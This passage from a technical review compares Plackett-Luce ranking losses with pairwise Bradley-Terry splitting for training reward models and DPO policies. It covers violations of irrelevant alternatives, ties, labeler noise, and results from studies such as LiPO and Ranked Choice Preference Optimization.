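Xu and colleagues also tested a neural reward model on the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 gave short answers and GPT-4 gave more informative ones. Each comparison in one training set had one answer from each model, while each comparison in the other had one GPT-3.5 answer and three from GPT-4. GPT-4 also simulated the labelers, following instructions to prefer an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one otherwise. It chose an informative answer about 70% of the time in both formats. Under IIA, adding two more informative answers would have cut the concise answer's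 share from 30% to 12.5%.

The reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. The one trained on sets of four did so less than half the time and tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher. The experiment shows that the error also occurs in a real neural network, but it used one main prompt and simulated labelers, with the two groups written into their instructions. Xu and colleagues argue from examples that people violate IIA, but they do not test this claim.

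Some training methods go wrong even with pairs. Inclusive learning, which aims to reflect the range of preferences in a population, treats the log-probability of a response as its reward. In an example from Xu and colleagues, 60% of people prefer a category with ten equivalent responses and 40% prefer another. If the second category also has ten responses, the trained model writes the first kind 60% of the time. If the second has 100, the figure falls to 13%, because the model spreads its probability over more responses. Xu and colleagues expect this to favor long answers, which can be phrased in more ways than short ones.

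### Near-duplicates in pairwise data

Near-duplicates can also distort a BTL reward model trained on ordinary pairs. This can happen when no set of worths fits every pair, because the fitted worths are then a compromise among the pairs, and extra copies change that compromise. In the example of a, a′ and b, the copy does no harm because all the pairs fit BTL exactly.

Suppose labelers prefer response d to e 60% of the time, d to f 60% of the time and e to f 75% of the time. If the developer collects every pair equally often, BTL ranks the responses by average win rate, which voting theorists call the Borda count. Response d wins 60% on average and e wins 57.5%, so d comes first. Adding a near-copy of f leaves d at 60% but raises e to 63.3%, because e beats both f and the copy about 75% of the time. BTL now ranks e above d, even though labelers still prefer d to e 60% of the time.

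*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) points out that a developer can merge exact copies of a response before training, but that language models rarely produce the same response twice. The harder requirement is that adding an approximate copy should hardly change the rewards of the existing responses, and that the copy should get nearly the same reward as the original. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) reports that standard BTL training fails this requirement, but that a weighted version of the loss can meet it if preferences change smoothly as responses change.

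### Missing tests on human rankings

Near-duplicates break IIA, and so can decoys. A decoy is an added option that is clearly worse than one of two existing options but not the other, and it can make the option that beats it more attractive. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) lists adding a decoy among the changes to a set of options that alter people's choices. In RLHF, a friendly answer with an obvious mistake might make a friendly, correct answer look better than a dry one.

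Decoys are a worse problem for pair splitting than near-duplicates because a decoy changes the order of the other responses and a near-duplicate doesn't. With a decoy present, a pair taken from a longer ranking differs from the same pair judged separately. Neither estimator can correct for this if labelers always see the decoy.

There seems to be no published test of IIA, or of how well PL fits, on people's rankings of language-model responses. The closest study is *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which 530 people in 52 countries ranked four models. Each person talked to all four in each of four trials, giving about 2,100 rankings. The team fitted PL to these rankings to compare ways of personalizing a model, not to test PL. Because everyone ranked the same four models, the study can't show whether the odds between two models change when the rest of the set changes. The released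 data could still support a test of fit, since rankings of four leave twenty predictions to check, but a poor fit might come from differences between people rather than a violation of IIA.

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) applies a more direct test of IIA to Llama 3 models acting as judges. The test keeps responses A and B, replaces C with D, and checks whether the order of A and B reverses. A version with people would need a control group that ranks the same set twice, because a labeler's choices can vary. If A beats B with probability 2/3 whatever else is present, two independent rankings will disagree about A and B 44% of the time without any violation of IIA.

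Tests on AI judges can't settle the question for people. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o simulate each of their participants, it reproduced the overall order of the models but predicted individual judgments much less accurately than people's own consistency would allow. It also showed a stronger bias toward certain screen positions than the participants did.

### Less careful choices further down the list

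PL assumes that a labeler makes later picks as carefully as the first. Economists, who call PL with features the rank-ordered logit model, have long doubted this. Yan and Yoo (2014) say in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification* that the estimated weights often change significantly with how many places in the ranking are used in the fit. The usual explanation is that people rank their less preferred options incoherently.

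In the running example, suppose labelers make the first pick as PL predicts but choose second place by tossing a coin. A fit to the first picks alone still gives worths of 4, 2 and 1. Pair splitting gives 2.5, 1.4 and 1, and the full-ranking estimator gives 2.2, 1.2 and 1. Both make the responses look too similar because they include the coin tosses in the fit as if they were judgments. The full-ranking estimator does slightly worse because it gives more weight to the bottom of the ranking, where the noise is.

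Yan and Yoo show that a wrong assumption about the noise can also make estimates change, so changing estimates do not prove that labelers were careless. For example, if labelers eliminate the worst response first, with equal care throughout, their first picks imply worths of 5.8, 2.7 and 1, whereas their full rankings, as shown earlier, imply 3.7, 1.9 and 1. Yoo (2012), in *The perceived unreliability of rank-ordered data*, finds that even a minor departure from the assumed noise, such as normal noise in place of Gumbel, can make the estimates unstable.

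Some people can't rank everything, though. Fok, Paap and van Dijk warn in *A rank-ordered logit model with unobserved heterogeneity in ranking capabilities* (2012) that using complete rankings from such people can cause substantial bias. They therefore estimate each person's ranking ability along with the preferences. In an earlier version, *A rank-ordered logit model with unobserved heterogeneity in ranking* (2007), van Dijk, Fok and Paap sort people into hidden groups, each with a different assumed ability. This gave more accurate estimates than using only first choices, as long as some people could rank beyond their first choice.

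The noise also may not grow steadily toward the bottom of a ranking. *Exponential-Family Random Graph Models for Rank-Order Relational Data* (2012) compares people's rankings of their acquaintances with records of whom they interacted with. The middle ranks were the least accurate. If labelers also find the best and worst responses easiest to identify, discarding the bottom of each ranking would throw away some of the better judgments. However, ranking acquaintances is very different from judging text, so this result is only a reason to check whether labelers' rankings show the same pattern.

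### Sorting by comparing pairs

A labeler might also rank three responses by comparing them two at a time. A natural method is to compare the first two, then compare the third with the lower-ranked one. If the third wins, the labeler compares it with the higher-ranked one too. Suppose each comparison independently follows BTL, and the labeler always reads a, b and c in that order.

Response c has to win twice to reach the top, and if it loses to the lower response, the labeler never compares it with the higher one. The odds of a over c in the finished rankings are therefore 8, double the true value. The odds of b over c rise from 2 to 3.1, while those of a over b stay at 2. Shuffling the reading order corrects this. Averaged over all orders, the odds return to 4 for a over c and 2 for the other two pairs, so splitting the rankings into pairs recovers the true worths. The same holds for any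 three responses whose separate comparisons follow BTL.

The next table compares this with other ways of ranking the three responses. In every row the underlying worths are 4, 2 and 1, and the fits assume unlimited data.

| How labelers rank | Winner-only fit | Pair splitting | Full-ranking fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best first, as in PL | 4, 2, 1 | 4, 2, 1 | 4, 2, 1 |
| Best first, with twice the noise in the second pick | 4, 2, 1 | 3.2, 1.7, 1 | 3.0, 1.6, 1 |
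| Best first, with a random second pick | 4, 2, 1 | 2.5, 1.4, 1 | 2.2, 1.2, 1 |
| Worst first | 5.8, 2.7, 1 | 4, 2, 1 | 3.7, 1.9, 1 |
| Placing one response at a time, in shuffled order | 4.7, 2.2, 1 | 4, 2, 1 | 3.8, 1.9, 1 |
| Comparing every pair and starting again after a cycle | 8, 3.3, 1 | 6.0, 2.5, 1 | 5.6, 2.3, 1 |

Splitting rankings into pairs works as long as those pairs follow BTL. Using only the winner works whenever the first pick follows the softmax, even if the rest of the ranking is worthless. The full-ranking estimator works only if every stage follows PL. The last row shows results for the Mallows-Bradley-Terry model, where all three fits exaggerate the differences between items.

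A developer can check whether PL describes the labelers by fitting the same rankings in all three ways. If the estimates differ by more than chance would explain, it does not. The pattern of differences may suggest the cause but can't establish it, because several departures from the model can occur together.

### Ties

PL does not allow for ties, and developers often discourage them. The annotators for *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, ranked four responses at a time and could mark a tie only in exceptional cases, after trying secondary criteria. Forcing a choice does little harm if labelers guess at random, since BTL predicts nearly even splits between similarly good responses. But if they choose by something minor, such as length, the reward model will learn to reward it.

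The way the developer handles ties changes the rewards. Suppose 50 of 100 labelers prefer a to b, 20 prefer b and 30 report a tie. Dropping the ties gives odds of 50 to 20, or 2.5. Counting each tie as half a win for each side, which is equivalent to breaking ties at random, gives 65 to 35, or about 1.9.

Whether dropping or splitting the ties gives a better estimate depends on why labelers report them. One model assumes they report a tie whenever the two scores are closer than some threshold. With BTL noise, the probability that a wins is then w(a)/[w(a) + t·w(b)], where t grows with the threshold. This model fits these 100 answers with odds of 2 and t = 2, so dropping the ties overstates the difference and splitting them understates it. Another model makes the probability of a tie proportional to the square root of the product of the two worths. Under that model, dropping the ties gives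 the correct odds of 2.5.

When a ranking contains a tie, a developer who splits the ranking into pairs can leave out the tied pair or count it as half a win for each response. With the full-ranking loss, the developer must break the tie or change the model. Breaking ties by the order in which the responses were stored adds a preference that nobody expressed. The R package described in *Modelling rankings in R* fits an extended PL model that includes ties.

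### Sensitivity near certain preferences

Even when BTL and PL hold, small changes in the data can sharply change some of their predictions. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) studies the case where a developer uses BTL to infer one preference from two others by multiplying their odds.

Suppose i beats k with probability 0.99 and k beats j with probability 0.02. The odds are 99 and about 1/49, and their product is about 2, so the model predicts that i beats j with probability 0.67. If training changes the first probability to 0.9801, the prediction falls to 0.50, and if training changes it to 0.9999, the prediction rises to 0.995 (the paper prints 0.96, which doesn't match its formula). Near certainty, a shift of about one percentage point can change the odds about a hundredfold, and the odds that i beats j change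 by the same factor because the model multiplies the odds.

Xu and Kankanhalli call a probability M-sensitive to another if it changes more than M times as fast as the other does. In this example, the prediction changes about 22 times as fast as the probability of i over k. The area of the M-sensitive region is the share of all possible combinations of the two input probabilities where the prediction is M-sensitive. For BTL and M = 2, it is about 7%.

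For PL rankings of more than two responses, they study how the probability of one whole ranking depends on the probabilities of two others that differ only in the order of their last two responses. The area for one of these inputs is

β²/(6αM²),

where α is greater than 1, β is less than 1, and both depend on the reward gaps. With M = 2, this is always below 4.2%. Their theorem states that the PL region is smaller than the BTL region for every M above 1 and every K above 2. Adding more responses increases α and reduces β, so the region shrinks further. Xu and Kankanhalli conclude that longer rankings may make preference models more robust.

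But the theorem compares different quantities. For BTL, it measures how one pair's probability depends on another pair's, and for PL, how one whole ranking's probability depends on another's. Pairs in a PL model still follow BTL with the same rewards, so the prediction for i against j is exactly as sensitive to the other two pairs, and switching from the pairwise loss to the full-ranking loss does not remove this sensitivity. The areas also weight every combination of probabilities equally, while real data may fall mostly inside or outside the sensitive region.

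The training experiments don't test the theorem either, because they used only pairs. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with direct preference optimization on made-up preferences about dogs, cats and birds. The first animal beat the second in 99% of their comparisons, the second beat the third in anywhere from 0 to 100% of theirs, and no example compared the first with the third. The model's preference on the missing pair swung from nearly 0 to nearly 1 after fairly small changes in the data. Some of the large swings fell outside the predicted region, and the researchers suggest this may reflect the model's existing biases or difficulties in training. When the first two animals were evenly matched, the preference changed more gradually.

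Strong preferences occur in practice, but how often depends on the reward model. On 8,552 pairs from a public dataset, one NVIDIA reward model gave the preferred response a probability of at least 0.99 in 21% of cases, while an older model from OpenAssistant did so in 2%. Apart from the theorem, longer rankings could help because a labeler who ranks i, j and k together orders i and j directly, so the developer doesn't have to infer that preference from two extreme ones.

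### Other ranking models

If PL fits badly, a developer can choose a model that relaxes the assumption at fault. For near-duplicates, this means letting similar responses share some of their noise. A nested model groups similar responses and treats the choice between groups separately from the choice within a group. The rank-ordered probit model uses normal noise that can be correlated across options. Nair, Bhat and colleagues argue that the probit makes better use of consumer rankings than the rank-ordered logit, and that the poor reputation of ranking data comes partly from relying on the logit.

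If labelers become less careful as they rank, the developer can give each stage its own noise level so that later picks count for less. To account for decoys, the model must let a response's appeal depend on the other responses offered. *Choosing to Rank* (2018) builds such models by keeping PL's repeated picks but replacing the softmax with more flexible choice rules. These models have more parameters to estimate from the same rankings.

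In the Mallows model, as *Learning Rich Rankings* (2023) explains, a ranking's probability falls exponentially with the number of pairs it orders differently from a reference ranking. Suppose the reference is a, b, c and each disagreement halves the probability. The odds of picking a over c as the best are then 4 to 1 when b is present and 2 to 1 when it is absent, so the model doesn't satisfy IIA. It is also hard to fit in general and doesn't assign each response a reward, so it is less suitable for training a reward model.

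Yan and Yoo (2019), in *Semiparametric estimation of the random utility model with rank-ordered choice data*, present a method that assumes much less about the noise. With full rankings, it allows tastes to vary between people and noise to differ and correlate between options. The error of their basic estimator shrinks with the cube root of the number of observations, so halving the error takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for PL.

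### Reading and judging time

Longer rankings are only worth collecting if labelers can produce them accurately in a reasonable time. There is little published evidence on how time, agreement or fatigue changes with K when people rank language-model responses. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study worked for 52 minutes on average at £12 an hour, but most of the work was talking to the models and answering other questions, so these figures don't give the cost of a ranking.

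Survey designers often advise against asking people to rank more than about seven items. *Ranks in Sensory Measurement*, a brief methods note, claims that few judges can compare even five objects at once. Both limits are rules of thumb, and neither is based on paragraphs of text. InstructGPT's labelers ranked up to nine responses, which shows that they could complete the task but not that their ninth-place judgments were as reliable as their first-place ones.

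We can estimate the trade-off using the earlier table of pair equivalents, which assumes nearly equal rewards and labelers who follow PL. A ranking of four gives as much information as 3.83 independent pairs, and a ranking of nine gives as much as 12.34. Per response read, a ranking of four gives 1.9 times as much information as separate pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 2.7 times as much.

The comparison reverses in favor of separate pairs if we count judgments instead of reading. A yes-or-no comparison can at best halve the number of possible orders. Four responses have 24 orders and nine have 362,880, so in the worst case sorting them takes at least five and 19 comparisons, respectively. Dividing the pair equivalents by these minimums gives 0.77 pairs' worth of information per judgment for four responses and 0.65 for nine, compared with 1 for separate pairs. Sorting gives less per judgment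 because the results of some comparisons are easy to predict from earlier ones.

The better format therefore depends on whether reading or judging takes longer. The table shows how long a labeler spends per pair's worth of information under three sets of assumed reading and judging times, if the labeler makes the minimum number of judgments.

| Assumed seconds for the prompt, each response and each judgment | Separate pairs | Rankings of 4 | Rankings of 9 |
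|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 30 and 10 | 90 s | 50 s | 39 s |
| 20, 30 and 60 | 140 s | 115 s | 116 s |
| 5, 5 and 30 | 45 s | 46 s | 50 s |

Rankings save the most time when responses are long and easy to compare. When responses are short and take careful thought to tell apart, comparing separate pairs takes slightly less time. In the middle row, ranking nine responses has no advantage over ranking four.

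These times assume that labelers are equally accurate in every format. When responses have nearly equal rewards, information is inversely proportional to the square of the noise, so doubling the noise leaves a quarter of the information. In the first row, rankings of nine lose their advantage over pairs if labelers are about 50% noisier when ranking nine responses than when comparing two. For rankings of four, the break-even point is about 35%. A developer could measure the difference in noise in a pilot by having some labelers repeat the same comparisons in both formats.

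Best-worst scaling captures most of the information in a short ranking with less work for the labeler. The labeler names only the best and worst responses in a set, which settles five of the six pairs among four responses. Under PL with nearly equal rewards, this gives as much information as 3.58 separate pairwise comparisons, or 93% of the information in a full ranking of four. For nine responses, it gives as much as 8.5 comparisons, or 69% of the full ranking.

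Much of this value comes from the worst response. Naming the worst of four is worth 3.1 pairs, while naming the best is worth 1.5. That difference depends on the shape of the Gumbel noise and would reverse for labelers who follow the worst-first model. As with worst-only labels, splitting the answers into ordinary BTL pairs exaggerates the differences between the responses. With four responses, the exact PL probability of each answer is easy to calculate because only two complete rankings agree with it.

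## Experiments on training language models with rankings

The theory so far concerns how accurately a developer can recover rewards from rankings. More accurate rewards don't guarantee a better policy, which is what developers ultimately want. Many recent experiments skip the reward model and train the policy directly on preferences, using direct preference optimization (DPO) or a method derived from it.

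### How a ranking can train a policy directly

In the last stage of RLHF, the developer maximizes the average reward minus a penalty, which is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the policy π and a reference model π_ref, usually the policy's starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* starts from the known solution to this problem:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r/β), then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, which is far too many to compute. Solving the equation for the reward gives

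r(x, y) = β ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β ln Z(x).

We call the first term the response's score, s. It measures how much more probable the response is under the policy than under the reference model, and we can easily calculate it from the two networks. The second term depends only on the prompt.

The prompt term drops out of the PL formula. Since exp(r) equals exp(s) times Z(x)^β, the probability that a labeler picks the first of three responses is

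exp(r₁)/[exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃)] = Z(x)^β exp(s₁) / (Z(x)^β [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃)]),

and Z(x)^β cancels. The two remaining responses answer the same prompt, so they have the same factor, and it cancels again at the second pick. This happens at every stage of a ranking of any length. An earlier section explained that comparisons can't determine the overall level of the rewards for a prompt, and DPO works because it never needs that level.

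For a ranking of three responses, the loss is

L = ln[exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃)] − s₁ + ln[exp(s₂) + exp(s₃)] − s₂.

This is the full-ranking loss from earlier with scores in place of rewards. Minimizing it trains the policy directly, so the developer doesn't need a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

In the running example, a, b and c have worths of 4, 2 and 1. Suppose β is 0.5, the value that *Direct Preference Optimization* uses for summaries. The policy matches these worths if it makes response a 16 times as probable as the reference model does, makes b four times as probable and leaves c unchanged. It matches them equally well if it multiplies the three probabilities by 0.8, 0.2 and 0.05, which makes even the best response less likely than under the reference model, because the loss depends only on how the responses' probabilities change relative to one another.

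At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every score is zero. If the labeler ranks a, b, c, the PL loss pushes their scores by +0.67, +0.17 and −0.83. Pair splitting pushes them by +1, 0 and −1, so only the PL loss pushes up the second-place response's score in the first update.

The same substitution works for other kinds of feedback. *STAIF* (2026) keeps only the first pick, so its loss compares one good response with several worse ones. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) uses the PL probability of a partial order. This gives the ordinary DPO loss for a single comparison and the PL version of that loss for a complete ranking.

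### A fair baseline

Many DPO experiments keep only one pair of responses from each ranking, often the best and the worst. With five ranked responses per prompt, this discards three. If a Plackett-Luce loss on all five then trains a better policy, the improvement could come from the loss or from the three extra responses.

Testing the loss alone requires training both methods on the same responses in the same order. The pairwise method should use all ten pairs from each ranking. It should also keep them in the same batch, because InstructGPT's developers found that scattering them across batches led to overfitting.

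One of the earliest papers, *Direct Preference Optimization*, derives the Plackett-Luce version of its training objective but doesn't test it. In one experiment, the researchers sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 movie-review openings and used a sentiment classifier to label all six pairs from each set of four.

*Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (2023) introduced PRO, which trains the policy to prefer the best response to all the others, then the second best to those that remain, and so on. The paper distinguishes PRO from the PL model because PL traditionally describes one fixed set of candidates, while each prompt in PRO has its own responses. The parameters therefore describe different things, but the loss has the same form.

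The developers of Starling trained their PL reward model on rankings from Nectar, the dataset with seven responses per prompt. The title of their 2024 paper describes the method as reinforcement learning from AI feedback. *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark of reward models, includes scores for the Starling model. Those scores also depend on the underlying network and the training data, so they don't isolate the effect of the PL loss.

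By 2024, researchers were treating the PL loss as one of several options. *MPPO* (2024), for example, defines it under the name List-MLE, which comes from research on ranking search results, and also defines pairwise losses.

### Equal results on the same eight responses

The clearest comparison is in *LiPO*, by Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024). They used two public datasets, one of Reddit summaries and one of helpful dialogue. For each prompt, they sampled eight responses from a language model. A reward model with 11 billion parameters, trained on human comparisons, compared every pair, and they ranked the responses by average probability of winning.

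Liu and colleagues trained one policy with the PL loss and another with the DPO loss on all pairs from the same lists. They also tested their own method, LiPO-λ, which gives the pairs different weights. Another language model, PaLM 2, compared each policy's responses with the reference responses in the dataset. The table shows how often each policy's responses won.

| Data and size of policy | Responses per prompt | Who ranked them | Pair splitting | PL loss | LiPO-λ |
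|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 770 million parameters | 8 | Reward model | 67.1% | 67.1% | 68.3% |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 8 | Reward model | 44.8% | 43.3% | 47.9% |
| Summaries, 11 billion | 8 | Reward model | 82.4% | 82.0% | 83.8% |
| Dialogue, 11 billion | 8 | Reward model | 68.8% | 68.8% | 69.8% |
| OpenAssistant, 770 million | 3 | People | 25.5% | 23.5% | 27.1% |

With eight responses, pair splitting and the PL loss differ by less than half a point in three of the four comparisons. For the small dialogue policy, pair splitting leads by 1.6 points. Each win rate has a margin of error of about one point, so that lead is borderline. The margins cover only the choice of test prompts, and a second training run with the same loss could give a different result.

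Human raters also found little difference between the pair-splitting and PL policies. Each rater saw three responses, one from each method, and chose the best. For summaries, they preferred the pair-splitting policy 19% of the time, the PL policy 16%, and LiPO-λ 40%. For dialogue, they preferred the first two 20% of the time each and LiPO-λ 27%. The remaining cases were ties.

OpenAssistant is the only dataset in the table whose responses people ranked directly. Liu and colleagues trained on about 2,600 prompts with three ranked responses each and tested on 155. By our calculation, the two-point lead for pair splitting is a difference of three test prompts, which is far too few to show that either loss is better.

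### More responses or a better likelihood

Liu and colleagues also varied the number of responses per prompt. Both DPO losses, pairwise and PL, gave better results with longer lists than with pairs, so a developer doesn't need the PL loss to benefit from additional responses. Part of the benefit may come from training on more text.

LiPO-λ did better than both losses, and it was the only method that kept improving as lists grew longer. It multiplies each pair's term in the pairwise loss by a weight with two parts. The first part grows with the difference between the two responses' labels, which here are their average winning probabilities. The second depends on where the policy currently ranks the responses, and it is about 20 times as large for a pair ranked first and second as for a pair ranked seventh and eighth.

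These weights let LiPO-λ use information that the other losses ignore. Suppose the reward model labels one list of three responses 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01, and another list 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. The PL loss and pair splitting treat both lists as the same ranking, but LiPO-λ gives much more weight to the pairs in the first list.

The weights also mean that LiPO-λ doesn't estimate PL worths. As an earlier section showed, weighting pairs by their distance in the ranking distorts the odds between them. LiPO-λ is designed to improve a measure from search engines that rewards putting the best items near the top. Its success therefore supports using the labels' sizes and concentrating on the top of the list, but it isn't evidence for the PL likelihood.

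### Top-two lists in Ranked Choice Preference Optimization

In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2025) reported a much larger advantage for fitting whole rankings. Their framework, Ranked Choice Preference Optimization (RCPO), extends DPO to any suitable model of how people choose one or several responses from a set. They presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

Tang and Feng sampled five responses to each of about 64,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset and used Skywork, an eight-billion-parameter reward model, to score and rank them. They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on different parts of these rankings. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of an older GPT-4 model on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. One column gives the AlpacaEval 2 result adjusted for answer length. They also scored Arena-Hard with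 a second judge, but didn't report that result for the policy trained on seven pairs.

| Training data for each prompt | Loss | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4.1-mini | Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-5-mini | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst of five | DPO | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% | 25.9% | 1.5 hours |
| Seven pairs from the top-two list | DPO | 38.5% | 33.0% | 29.6% | Not reported | 11.5 hours |
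| Best of five | First pick of PL | 48.1% | 41.3% | 35.6% | 25.1% | 3.5 hours |
| Top two of five | First two picks of PL | 47.7% | 40.1% | 35.8% | 24.9% | 3.5 hours |

The relevant comparison is between the second and fourth rows, which use the same top-two lists. The PL loss leads by 9 points on AlpacaEval, 6 on Arena-Hard, and 12 (64% to 52%) on test prompts from UltraFeedback.

The training times suggest a problem with the pairwise baseline. Training on seven pairs per prompt took almost eight times as long as training on one, as we would expect if the program treated every pair as a separate training example, which InstructGPT's developers did at first. If the pairs were grouped by prompt, training should take about as long as with the PL loss.

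Overfitting also seems to explain the pairwise results better than a lack of information does. The seven pairs include the pair of best and worst responses, yet training on all seven gave worse results than training on that pair alone. Liu and colleagues, who calculated the pairwise loss on whole lists, found that more responses helped. Tang and Feng's result is therefore good evidence against training on ungrouped pairs, but weak evidence against the pairwise loss.

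The PL loss's lead over ordinary DPO with one pair also depends on the measure. With top-two lists, the PL loss scores 7 points higher on AlpacaEval, but the gain disappears when the scores are adjusted for length, so longer answers probably account for much of it. On Arena-Hard, the PL loss scores 3 points higher than DPO with one judge and 1 point lower with the other.

Adding the second pick to the PL loss changed every measure in the table by no more than a point or so. By the calculation in an earlier section, though, a top-two list from five responses would carry about twice as much information as a winner-only choice if the rankings followed PL and the responses were nearly equal.

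Changing the probability model had a larger effect. Tang and Feng also tried a version of the Mallows model, in which choices depend only on the order of the responses and not on how far apart they are. With one pair per prompt, replacing the DPO loss with the loss from this model raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 40.2% to 48.7%, which matched the PL results on longer lists without additional responses. The smoothed form of this loss has only a small gradient on pairs that the policy gets very wrong, so a mislabeled pair may do less harm.

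With the Mallows loss, using the top one, two, three or four of five responses gave win rates of 51.2%, 53.0%, 52.6% and 51.1%. The standard errors are about 1.7 points, so the best length is unclear. Tang and Feng suggest that ordering the lower places is harder to do reliably and burdens annotators. A reward model produced these rankings, so annotator fatigue can't explain these results.

They also report that the Mallows loss on top-two lists roughly matched DPO's full-data performance with about 40% of the prompts. However, each of those prompts has five responses, while DPO trained on two per prompt. Since 40% of five is two, both methods trained on about the same number of responses, so the Mallows loss needs fewer prompts but may not need much less computation.

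### Rankings from a vision-language model

Katkuri and colleagues had the vision-language model GPT-5.6 Luna rank pictures of a robot arm, and they compared the two losses on these rankings. After a warm-up period, each round of training had four new rankings of three to five pictures. They trained one reward model with the PL loss and another with pair splitting, and used each to train the robot by reinforcement learning.

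The table gives the average success rate over five training runs, with the PL loss first and pair splitting second.

| Pictures per ranking | Opening a drawer | Closing a door | Pressing a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74% / 83% | 40% / 44% | 22% / 36% |
| 4 | 86% / 84% | 48% / 52% | 41% / 45% |
| 5 | 81% / 89% | 54% / 47% | 26% / 7% |

Pair splitting did better in six of the nine comparisons and PL in three, with average success rates of 54% for pair splitting and 52% for PL. In the button-pressing task with five pictures, PL succeeded 26% of the time and pair splitting 7%. This is the only difference with a p-value below 0.05, and correcting for the nine comparisons raises that p-value from 0.045 to 0.405. Katkuri and colleagues describe this result as evidence that keeping the full ranking can help, but one such result among nine could easily occur by chance.

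Five runs are enough to detect only a very large effect. We calculate from the reported p-values that, in eight of the nine comparisons, the two losses would have had to differ by roughly 30 points or more to reach significance, even without the correction. When the researchers reduced the feedback to one ranking of three pictures per round, success rates in individual runs ranged from 0% to 85% with PL and from 0% to 100% with pair splitting.

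The data also differ between the two methods in this experiment. Both methods receive the same number of rankings of the same size, but each robot collects its own pictures, so a reward model that trains a better policy early on will later receive more pictures of successful attempts. M-AUPO's experiments had a similar complication, because the choice of loss affected which responses the algorithm selected for ranking.

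Ranking more pictures did not clearly help either. A reward model trained on four separate pairs per round achieved 89%, 39% and 38% on the three tasks, an average of 55%, compared with 54% for PL with five pictures per ranking. For opening a drawer, a policy trained on the simulator's true reward achieved only 86%, so a better loss could show little advantage on that task.

### Studies that compare lists with a few pairs

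Other recent studies report advantages for listwise training over baselines that use fewer responses. *ADPO* (2025) tests several methods in 12 simulated settings with different kinds of noise. Listwise methods perform best in 11 of them, but they use every item in a group, while the pairwise methods use only a sample of the pairs. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the advantage comes from the loss and how much from the additional data.

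*Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) has the same limitation, because its comparison with DPO changes three things at once. The DPO baseline learns from two sampled responses at a time, while the new method uses the whole list, learns from a distribution over it, and combines several kinds of preference. For one language model, the new method raises average accuracy on six benchmarks from 43.7% with DPO to 46.2%.

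The word "listwise" can also refer to methods that don't use rankings. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) trains on groups of responses that the current policy generates during reinforcement learning, and the paper distinguishes this from learning on ranked preferences. Its results therefore don't show whether PL or pair splitting works better.

### When the rankings contain no randomness

The PL model treats rankings as partly random, but sorting responses by a reward model's scores gives the same ranking every time. Liu and colleagues made their lists of eight this way, as Tang and Feng did all their training rankings.

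The efficiency calculation in an earlier section does not apply directly to such rankings. It measures how much the estimated rewards vary because labelers' rankings vary, but the order of a sorted list is not random once the responses are fixed. Although a different sample of prompts would still give different results, the PL formula doesn't describe that variation.

The reward model's mistakes also differ from PL noise. Independent errors tend to cancel out as the developer collects more rankings, but a reward model that overrates long answers does so in every list, and the policy will learn that preference however many lists the developer adds. An AI model that ranks responses directly, as in Katkuri and colleagues' study, may give varying rankings, but there is no reason to assume that they vary as PL predicts.

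Sorted lists also make the two losses more alike. If a always ranks above b and b above c, the policy can keep reducing either loss by moving their scores further apart. Once the gaps are large, the PL loss and the pair-splitting loss are both close to the sum of exp(−gap) over all pairs in the ranking. In the running example, the losses are 0.97 and 1.03 at the original rewards, but 0.249 and 0.251 if all the reward gaps triple. A policy that has learned the order confidently therefore gets almost the same training signal from both losses, which may be one reason Liu and colleagues found so little difference.

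*Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026), a study of image-generating models, criticizes pairwise losses because they set no limit on the gap between a winner and a loser. The PL loss has the same problem when the order never varies. The paper's method avoids this by using the reward model's scores to set a finite target for each image, so the benefit comes from the scores rather than from having a list.

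*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps the PL loss but allows for errors in the ranking. It considers the ranking that would give the policy the highest loss, which always lists the responses from lowest current score to highest. The method protects against wrong labels without assuming that the errors follow a PL model.

A developer who has a reward model's scores could satisfy PL's assumptions by adding Gumbel noise to the scores before sorting. The theory would then apply, with the scores as the true rewards, but the noise would hide information that the developer already has. It would be simpler to train on the probability that the scores imply for each pair, such as 0.8 for a over c, instead of recording a win for a.

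Using the scores as direct targets is less reliable. Liu and colleagues trained a policy to make each response's DPO score equal its average winning probability, and it won only 39.9% of comparisons for summaries and 22.0% for dialogue. One likely reason is that the DPO score leaves out a term that depends on the prompt. The average winning probability within a list is always 0.5, but a policy can't make every response more probable than the reference model does, so the average DPO score over the reference model's own responses can't be above zero. Losses that compare responses to the same prompt avoid this conflict.

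### Choosing a loss for the same rankings

None of these experiments shows that the PL loss trains a better language model than pair splitting when both use the same rankings and pair splitting keeps each ranking's pairs together. Liu and colleagues came closest to a direct test and found differences of at most two points, most of them in favor of pair splitting.

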